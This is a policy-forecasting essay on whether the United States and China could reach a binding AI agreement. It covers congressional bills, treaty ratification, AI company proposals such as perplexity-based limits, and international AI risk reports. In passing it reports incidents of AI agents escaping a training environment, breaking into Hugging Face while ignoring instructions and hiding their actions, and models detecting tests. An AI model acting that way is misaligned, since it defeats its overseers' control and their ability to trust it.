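By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and is the main source for the table.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
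| Testing | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Power to block release | Commerce Secretary can stop a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Every advanced model needs approval before release | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
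| Sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Stage | House discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate | Revised House bill |

Obernolte has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan is still talking to him. Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Six months earlier, even the leading bipartisan draft had included preemption of state law.

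The SAFE AI Act matters most for a treaty. It would let CAISI, the federal testing centre, require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them, which could include compute. Most proposed treaties would limit the same things. A president with this power could carry out an international limit by instructing a regulator, without going back to Congress. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, so they would start in January 2029 if the bill became law on 1 July 2027.

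Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, so the two approaches may overlap on this point.

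A bill's introduction is weak evidence that it will pass, because any member of Congress can introduce one and only a few percent become law. Forecasters should wait for committee votes and, above all, Republican sponsors before updating.

### What the midterms change

Democrats won control of both chambers in November and take over in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects this could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Democrats will choose the committee chairs, issue subpoenas and decide which bills get a vote. They can also put AI rules into bills Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill.

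Democrats cannot pass an ordinary law alone, even with a Senate majority. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a party with 51 seats needs nine votes from the other side. The president can then veto the bill, and an override takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Congress overrode Trump only once in his first term, in January 2021, on the defence bill. If he vetoed a frontier AI bill, about as many Republicans would have to defy him as did then.

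Trump holds the veto until January 2029. Until then he also holds the power to open talks with Beijing, which no congressional majority can take over. A forecast for 2028 therefore depends mostly on what Trump wants, while a forecast for 2030 also covers almost two years under another president.

### How the United States approves a treaty

The president's representatives negotiate and sign a treaty, and the president sends it to the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee examines it and may propose conditions. The full Senate then votes, and approval needs two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can defeat the treaty. The president can ratify the treaty, making it binding on the United States, only after the Senate approves it. If the treaty requires changes in domestic law, both chambers must usually pass separate legislation.

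A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which is hard to get, but treaties have passed by wide margins when the president who negotiated them came from the more sceptical party. Senators approved Reagan's INF Treaty by 93 to 5 in 1988. In 1999 they voted 51 to 48 against a complete ban on nuclear tests that President Clinton had signed. An AI treaty from Trump might therefore pass more easily than the same text from a Democrat, because few Republicans would want to vote against him.

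Presidents have made more than 90% of American international agreements since the Second World War without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. In these executive agreements, the president relies on existing powers or on ordinary majorities in both chambers of Congress. Congress approved the 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union on long-range missiles by ordinary majorities. Executive agreements can bind the United States under international law, so they would count as binding for the forecast.

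However, the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars the president from committing the country to militarily significant limits on its forces or weapons without a treaty or authority from Congress. An agreement on military AI could fall under that law, but one on incident reports almost certainly would not.

### The argument that domestic law must come first

The argument that American law must come first has three premises: a government cannot promise what it cannot enforce, its negotiators need a coalition at home, and rivals will not rely on promises its legislature has not approved. Each is partly true but has counterexamples.

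**Enforcement.** If Trump promised that no American company would exceed a training limit, he would have no federal law to stop one that did. The accord would not help, because a company that broke it would face only criticism.

But some promises, such as the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, concern only the government's own conduct. The president also already has some power over companies. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, to make developers report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A new president can easily undo such an order, as Trump did on his first day back in office.

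Treaties have also led to domestic law. In 1913 Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, and federal courts struck it down as an intrusion on the states. In 1916 the United States signed a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the same birds, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1920. In this case the treaty had to come first, because it gave Congress a power that the courts had denied it.

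The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more cautionary example. The United States ratified it in April 1997, but Congress passed the law applying it to private companies only in October 1998, and international inspectors first visited American commercial plants in 2000. AI developers would release several generations of models during a three-year delay like this. A treaty can come before domestic law, but its limits on companies may not work until Congress passes that law.

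**A coalition at home.** The political scientist Robert Putnam gave this premise its standard form in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He describes diplomacy as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with a foreign government while trying to satisfy the people at home who can block the deal. He calls the deals a country would approve its win-set, and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

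Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agreement's strictness can range from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a complete halt). China would accept anything from 30 to 60, because a weaker deal would not justify opening its data centres. The Senate would accept at most 20, because American companies would have to bear the whole cost of new limits. These ranges, or win-sets, do not overlap. If Congress had already imposed limits of 35, a treaty at 40 would cost companies little more, and the Senate might accept anything up to 45. The governments could then agree on any level between 30 and 45.

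A treaty can attract its own supporters, though. A senator who opposes limits on American companies alone might support them if China had to accept the same ones, and only a treaty can offer that. In the example, the prospect of Chinese limits might raise the Senate's maximum to 45 without any earlier law. Kennedy also won support after the negotiations, when his promise to continue underground testing reassured the military chiefs, and the Senate approved the 1963 test ban by 80 votes to 19. A domestic law would be encouraging evidence of a coalition, but 60 votes for safety tests are seven short of the 67 that a treaty could need, and some of the 60 may oppose any international limits.

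Foreign governments have reason to be wary of American promises that haven't been ratified. President Carter signed the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate.

The United States and the Soviet Union largely kept to the limits in the 1979 SALT II agreement until 1986, although it was never ratified, because each wanted the other to do so. Ratification doesn't guarantee that a country will stay in a treaty either. The United States ratified the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty but withdrew in 2002 after giving six months' notice. A federal AI law would reassure Beijing more than an executive order, since Congress would have to repeal it, but Congress would not have to give China notice before doing so.

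The argument therefore overstates what must happen before talks begin or a treaty is signed, but it is much more convincing about what must happen before limits on private companies take effect. The 1963 test ban needed no new law for companies because governments did the testing. An AI treaty would mostly restrict private companies, so domestic law matters more here than it did then.

### When domestic rules make a treaty less likely

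Domestic law can also reduce the demand for a treaty. Voters who believe federal inspectors have made AI safe may stop asking for more, and legislators who have just fought over a difficult bill may not want to start on a treaty. Public interest in CFCs faded in the same way after the American aerosol ban of 1978.

American limits could weaken China's interest in an agreement too. In the example above, a Chinese government that wanted American companies to slow down would already have gained a limit of 35 without giving up anything. Putnam observed that a small win-set can help in bargaining, because negotiators can truthfully say that their legislature will accept nothing more. American negotiators would lose some of that advantage once Congress had accepted strict limits at home.

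Opponents would also attack such a law as unilateral restraint. The Sanders–Casar ban is the most vulnerable to this criticism, since it would stop American development while Chinese companies continued. A backlash could lead to repeal, or it could push companies that cannot escape the rules to demand that foreign competitors face them too. The outcome probably depends on whether the companies expect the law to last.

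The charge would be only partly fair, because China already has binding AI rules. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass security assessments and register with the authorities, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. These rules deal mainly with content and public services rather than the training of frontier models. But Beijing therefore has regulators with power over its developers, and could probably turn an international promise into domestic rules faster than Washington could.

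### Signposts in Congress

The table's probabilities are illustrative and start from a 5% chance of an agreement by 2030. The three rows on testing, blocking and international limits describe increasingly strong laws, so a forecaster should count only the strongest one that passes.

| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance if an agreement is coming | Chance if none is | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not |
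|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress overrides state frontier laws without binding federal standards | 5% | 10% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| A federal law requires outside testing of frontier models | 45% | 20% | 11% | 3.5% |
| A federal law lets the government block a model's release | 30% | 8% | 16% | 3.9% |
| A federal law lets a regulator apply limits agreed with other countries | 15% | 2% | 28% | 4.4% |

A testing law gets a modest ratio because the hacking incidents of 2026 would make one fairly likely even if no government wanted a treaty. A clause on internationally agreed limits would be much better evidence, because it would have no purpose without an agreement. According to the American Action Forum, the June draft had a section on international cooperation, but a general instruction to cooperate would not count as such a clause.

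How a bill becomes law also matters. If Trump signed the SAFE AI Act willingly, he would have accepted the principle of federal limits, and he is the president who would have to negotiate with Xi. If Congress passed it over his veto, the regulator would gain the same powers, but the chance of a treaty before January 2029 would hardly rise.

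## What frontier AI companies say and do about international rules

AI companies strongly influence whether a federal law or treaty that would restrict them passes. In autumn 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for shared limits on AI development. AI companies have called for limits before while opposing actual bills, so a forecaster has to consider what companies give up by making such requests.

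### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman set out two principles. The first is to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The second is that developers should prove they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, they would have to prove that people can still keep track of what a model is doing.

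Altman and Brockman ask other companies to agree on common standards so that cautious developers do not fall behind. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they do not propose a level for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. They also do not mention government involvement, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

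AI companies may not be able to coordinate alone. Anthropic's chief executive warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that laboratories cannot deal with the risks alone, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control calls for slowdowns*.

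### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed as a shared metric on 22 November. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Over a text of N tokens, with p the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

**log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p**

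Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI uses a set of its own internal code as the test text, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

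Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He suggests that developers commit to staying below a shared limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Most treaty proposals limit computing operations, but these limits become looser as developers learn to do more with less computing power. A limit based on perplexity avoids this problem.

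But companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one company divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64, and only the second company has crossed a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem.

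A harder problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores on OpenAI's own figures, although the models came almost three years apart.

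Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December and published his company's loss curve (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes his comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan adds that companies could make their loss figures look worse without weakening their models, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He would also track finished models' abilities, their skill at evading monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

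This exchange is useful preparation for a treaty because governments would face the same questions. They would also need a test text that both sides trust, since outsiders can't check scores on OpenAI's private code and DeepSeek can't check CAISI's secret tests. No Chinese developer has joined the exchange so far.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026, while Anthropic saw no need to pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that the company's coming Astra model might reach its "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the company needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), so a ten-week training run would take twelve weeks on the same hardware.

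OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Within days, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Later that month, an AI agent escaped from a training environment, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. Altman and Brockman write that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

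The pause is better evidence of sincerity than their statement, but a company whose agent has just escaped has to repair its security anyway, so only the delay beyond those repairs counts as evidence. OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 by 18 November, eleven weeks after GPT-6.

### Anthropic's broken promise and its new ones

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Kaplan told Time that month that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited its decision to drop the commitments, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic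 unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

Kaplan's defence makes economic sense, since one company's pause may only let another take the lead. But the same argument applies to every unilateral promise Anthropic or its rivals might make now. The original promise lasted about two and a half years, and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

Amodei has since moved towards rules that would bind everyone. In his earlier essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he urged people to intervene "as surgically as possible". By September he wanted outside evaluators embedded in every frontier company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments while taking verification seriously.

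In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he supports the three chip bills before Congress. That combination may be hard for China to accept and would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

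Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and says it will delay pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks. It will not use a frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training it. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes this rule in full. The legislation Amodei wants would set the period at 60 days or more. If new models arrived every eleven weeks, as OpenAI's did this autumn, a 14-day restriction would cover 18% of the time between them and a 60-day restriction would cover 78%.

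Reece also notes that Amodei worries mainly about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry about how much smarter than people it becomes. A treaty could limit either, but limiting the speed would require inspectors who can see how a company uses its models internally.

### The other developers

The other large companies have made weaker or older commitments. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu joined OpenAI and Anthropic in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so the promise binds them very little.

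Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This amounts to an argument for common rules, although the company does not ask for a treaty. The company released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026).

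In 2023, Microsoft called for governments to license the most capable models. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* describes the company's more recent plan for "humanist superintelligence", which mainly concerns how Microsoft will build its own systems. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call for AI safety in November, but Google and Meta did not.

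The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI was a more demanding test, because it helps companies comply with a law that regulators can enforce. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called other parts harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the law. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has since welcomed Amodei's September proposal.

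In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments written by a Chinese industry body. The commitments cover areas such as testing and transparency but do not limit AI capabilities. A Chinese company would be unlikely to endorse an international limit before the Chinese government did, so its endorsement would mostly be evidence of the government's position.

### Why companies prefer distant rules

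A company can want common rules for selfish reasons. Suppose slowing down alone would cost it $10 billion in lost business, while slowing down together with its rivals would cost $2 billion and bring safety benefits it values at $5 billion. It would gain $3 billion from a common rule but would probably lose heavily by acting first, so its refusal to stop alone would be weak evidence of insincerity. Fear of a rival can also make a company want common rules but refuse to stop alone. Altman has told employees about possible endings to the AI race, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs" (The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*).

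Companies may also hope that complying with an official standard will protect them in court. Amodei argues that obeying AI rules should not shield a company from liability. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was already winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked for a slowdown. A shared slowdown could help protect Anthropic's lead.

Some of the fear is probably real. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, notes that the AI company staff who signed the July appeal for tools to slow development included chief scientists and co-founders.

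A company that wants no rules can still praise a distant treaty at little expected cost, because its endorsement costs it money only if it changes the outcome. If a treaty would cost the company $10 billion and its support raises the chance of a treaty by 0.1 percentage points, the expected cost of that support is $10 million. If a state bill would cost only $1 billion but the company's support raises the bill's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, the expected cost is $50 million.

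OpenAI's record fits this pattern. In May 2023, its leaders' *Governance of superintelligence* called for strong public oversight of the most powerful future systems and suggested an international agency like the IAEA. It warned against applying similar standards to "technology far below this bar", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. The warning is reasonable for small models, but it also exempted everything OpenAI then sold. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, arguing that such rules should be federal.

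### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

Companies and their executives have also spent money to promote their views on domestic law. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who later co-signed OpenAI's call for limits. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees to support state candidates friendly to the industry.

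Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, opposed the 2025 attempt to override state AI laws, and in February 2026 announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. These actions commit the company more than essays do, though SB 53 mostly required things that Anthropic already did. None of them concerned a treaty, so they are much better evidence of which companies would accept domestic rules than of which would accept international ones.

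### Whether companies lead governments

The companies sometimes lead on technical details. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators about two weeks before the White House accord, which included outside auditors, and Altman has since presented perplexity as a way to develop the accord's standards. In diplomacy, the companies mostly act alongside governments. The plan for a US–China dialogue was public in July, before either chief executive had published his proposals, and the Hugging Face attack gave companies and governments the same reason to act. The companies also have reason to seek international rules if they expect domestic ones, as DuPont did in 1986.

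Their statements should therefore move the forecast very little. Suppose a call like OpenAI's was 85% likely in futures with an agreement by 2030 and 75% likely in futures without one. Seeing that call would raise a 5% estimate to 5.6%. The table gives illustrative chances for events that would be more informative.

| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance if an agreement is coming | Chance if none is | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not |
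|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several American developers issue another call for international limits | 95% | 90% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Three leading American developers adopt the same numerical limit, with outside checks | 45% | 20% | 11% | 3.5% |
| A leading American developer campaigns for a law that would enforce internationally agreed limits | 25% | 8% | 14% | 4.1% |
| Leading American and Chinese developers accept the same limit and the same inspectors | 15% | 2% | 28% | 4.4% |

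A common limit would be most convincing if it delayed a model that was ready to sell, since an insincere company could easily accept a limit that none of its models would reach for years. A campaign for enforceable limits would be stronger evidence coming from Meta, which has opposed related rules, than from Anthropic, which already supports some of them. The last event would need the consent of the US and Chinese governments, so it would be evidence about them as well as the companies.

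## International scientific assessments of AI risk

The companies' argument over how to measure a dangerous model is partly scientific. Governments can consult two international expert groups about it, the one that writes the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The two groups agree on much, which should make a treaty more likely if shared science helps produce treaties.

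### Who writes the reports, and which governments back them

The governments at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two short updates also came out in late 2025, because AI changes too fast for a yearly report. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management.

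Governments take part by nominating experts to an advisory panel. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second edition, say that the nominees gave only technical feedback and that they themselves had full discretion over the text. A government can therefore nominate an expert without accepting any of the findings.

The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity. They first met in March and published their preliminary report in July.

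| Assessment | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, January 2025 | Nominated an adviser | Nominated an adviser |
| Safety Report, February 2026 | Declined to back it | Nominated an adviser |
| UN panel, 2026 | Voted against the appointments, though two Americans serve | Voted for the appointments, and two Chinese scientists serve |

The vote on the UN panel was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against it. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

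American opposition is only weak evidence against a treaty, because seven months after that vote the same administration agreed to a dialogue on AI with Beijing. It seems to object to the UN's involvement more than to discussing the risks. If a refusal to back these reports was 70% likely given an agreement by 2030 and 85% likely given no agreement, it lowers a 5% estimate of the chance of an agreement to 4.2%. China's support is equally weak evidence for a treaty, since Beijing gave up almost nothing by offering it.

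### What the reports found

| Risk | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 | What neither settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary abilities, and experts disagree about future ones | Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking | How likely it is, and when |
| Cyberattacks | Attackers already use AI, but people still direct the attacks | AI finds flaws that experts missed for decades | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
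| Biological weapons | Developers could not rule out that their models would help novices | AI is lowering the expertise that an attacker needs | How much practical obstacles still protect us |

Both groups also warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and both describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that wait for proof of a danger may get it too late to act.

Some of the differences come from timing. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025. They cited a competition in which an AI system found 77% of the flaws organisers had planted in real software, but they knew of no real-world attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. By July the United Nations panel could describe Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On one test of reproducing known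 software flaws, the best score had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

The biological evidence is harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. But to make a weapon, a novice would need equipment, restricted materials and skill as well as good advice. Researchers cannot legally or safely test the whole process, so they measure how much AI helps people with harmless procedures that resemble parts of it. Early trials found little or no effect, but a more recent one found that AI helped substantially. The UN panel lists the extent of the biological risk among the questions it cannot yet answer with confidence.

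A forecaster should not count the two reports as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other, two of the Safety Report's senior advisers also sit on the UN panel, and the panel cites the Safety Report several times.

### Two definitions of losing control

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it has the necessary abilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that much the same three conditions had come together when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bengio said so in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release for the panel's first thematic brief.

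The risk had apparently gone from hypothetical to real in seven months, but the two groups define loss of control differently. The Safety Report defines it as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The UN brief defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The agents at Hugging Face ignored their instructions and hid what they were doing, but people stopped them. The attack therefore doesn't meet the Safety Report's definition but arguably meets the UN's, so a promise to report every loss of control would cover it only under the UN's definition.

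### Why the UN panel recommends no policy

The resolution that created the panel requires its reports to be relevant to policy but not prescriptive. The members argue that a purely scientific role should make their findings comparable across regions and "resilient to political cycles". Avoiding recommendations also made agreement easier. Forty people from countries with conflicting AI policies reached a broad consensus on the evidence in about three months, but they could hardly have agreed on a list of laws that quickly. Recommendations would also have supported the American complaint about overreach.

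The resolution also excludes military AI from the panel's scope, so the panel cannot assess human control over nuclear weapons, the subject of the Lima statement.

Keeping evidence separate from advice has been hard in practice. The panel called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and AI developers, which comes close to recommending its own parent organisation. At the report's launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Two days after the September brief, Bengio told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He can hold that view as an individual, but a government that distrusts the panel will not distinguish his personal views from his role on it.

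Critics have also questioned the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to its "structural opacity". They also argue that the panel treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a failure to align a model with human intentions, rather than as the company's failure to supervise its systems. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed such a panel in 2024, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

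The panel has some protections against outside influence. Its members promise not to take instructions from any government, and it names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund). But some members have close ties to the industry, including Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. On the attack, the panel did acknowledge that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked.

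The dispute over framing affects the case for a treaty. American courts and regulators could deal with the attack if it came from one company's carelessness. But if current training methods tend to produce disobedient agents, Chinese developers have the same problem, and both governments have a reason to limit it.

### Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists have gone further when speaking only for themselves. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that began in Britain in October 2023, bring together senior researchers from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants, among them Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed five "red lines": no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks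 by itself, or deceive its makers. Later that year, in Venice, they called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that governments could verify and enforce.

The same dangers appear in Chinese policy. The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, covered cyberattacks, help with biological and other weapons, and AI that might one day compete with humans for control. A second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The overlap likely arose because Chinese scientists who took part in the international discussions were also advising their own government. The Safety Report probably didn't cause it, since its first full edition came out four months after the original framework.

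Public attention in China is weaker evidence. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reported the UN's September warning straightforwardly, but a state news agency has little reason to hide an American company's failure. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) called the panel a "high-level collaboration mechanism", which fits China's general support for UN bodies.

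### Expert communities and the climate panel

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of how shared expertise could lead to a treaty. In a 1992 article, he described "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share values, a practical goal, standards of evidence and beliefs about what causes a problem. Leaders facing an unfamiliar problem ask these experts for advice. Some of the experts then gain posts in government, and if this happens in several countries, their governments develop similar goals. Haas had seen this in the Mediterranean, where governments that gave marine scientists influence took stronger measures against pollution.

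In the same journal issue, Emanuel Adler applied the theory to the Cold War. He argued that American strategists developed the idea that missile defences would speed up the arms race. In his account, contacts with Soviet scientists helped spread it before the two countries limited those defences in 1972.

AI researchers meet only part of Haas's definition of an epistemic community. They largely share standards for testing models, but they disagree about whether loss of control is plausible. Their access to power is also uneven. Xue Lan, who chairs China's AI safety association, took part in the Beijing dialogue, while the White House has kept its distance from the international reports.

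Climate change is the obvious test of the theory. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first report in August 1990. Its scientists were confident that human emissions were raising greenhouse gas levels in the atmosphere, but thought it would take another decade or more to detect the resulting warming unequivocally. Governments adopted a binding treaty, the UN climate convention, in May 1992, before that evidence was available.

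But the report was not the only cause of the convention. In December 1988 the General Assembly had asked the IPCC to suggest what a climate convention might contain, so governments were considering one before the report came out. Nobody has asked the UN's AI panel for anything similar. Governments also approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, which makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. They do not approve either of the AI reports this way.

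The convention did not stop emissions from rising. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024. They might have risen further without the convention, but scientific agreement did not outweigh the cost of giving up coal and oil, which was much higher than the cost of solving the ozone problem.

### Agreeing on a danger and agreeing on a limit

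The IPCC's first report calculated that keeping carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would take an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60%. Governments could have used that figure, but the UN climate convention instead aimed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, without saying how much was dangerous. It required members to report their emissions but set no binding limits on those emissions.

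Agreement that a risk exists can be enough for a treaty on reporting and cooperation. A treaty that limits AI also needs a measurable threshold so that the parties can tell whether anyone has broken it. Governments can choose that threshold instead of scientists. For example, governments eventually made a political choice to aim to keep warming below 2°C, which they could do because everyone measures temperature in much the same way.

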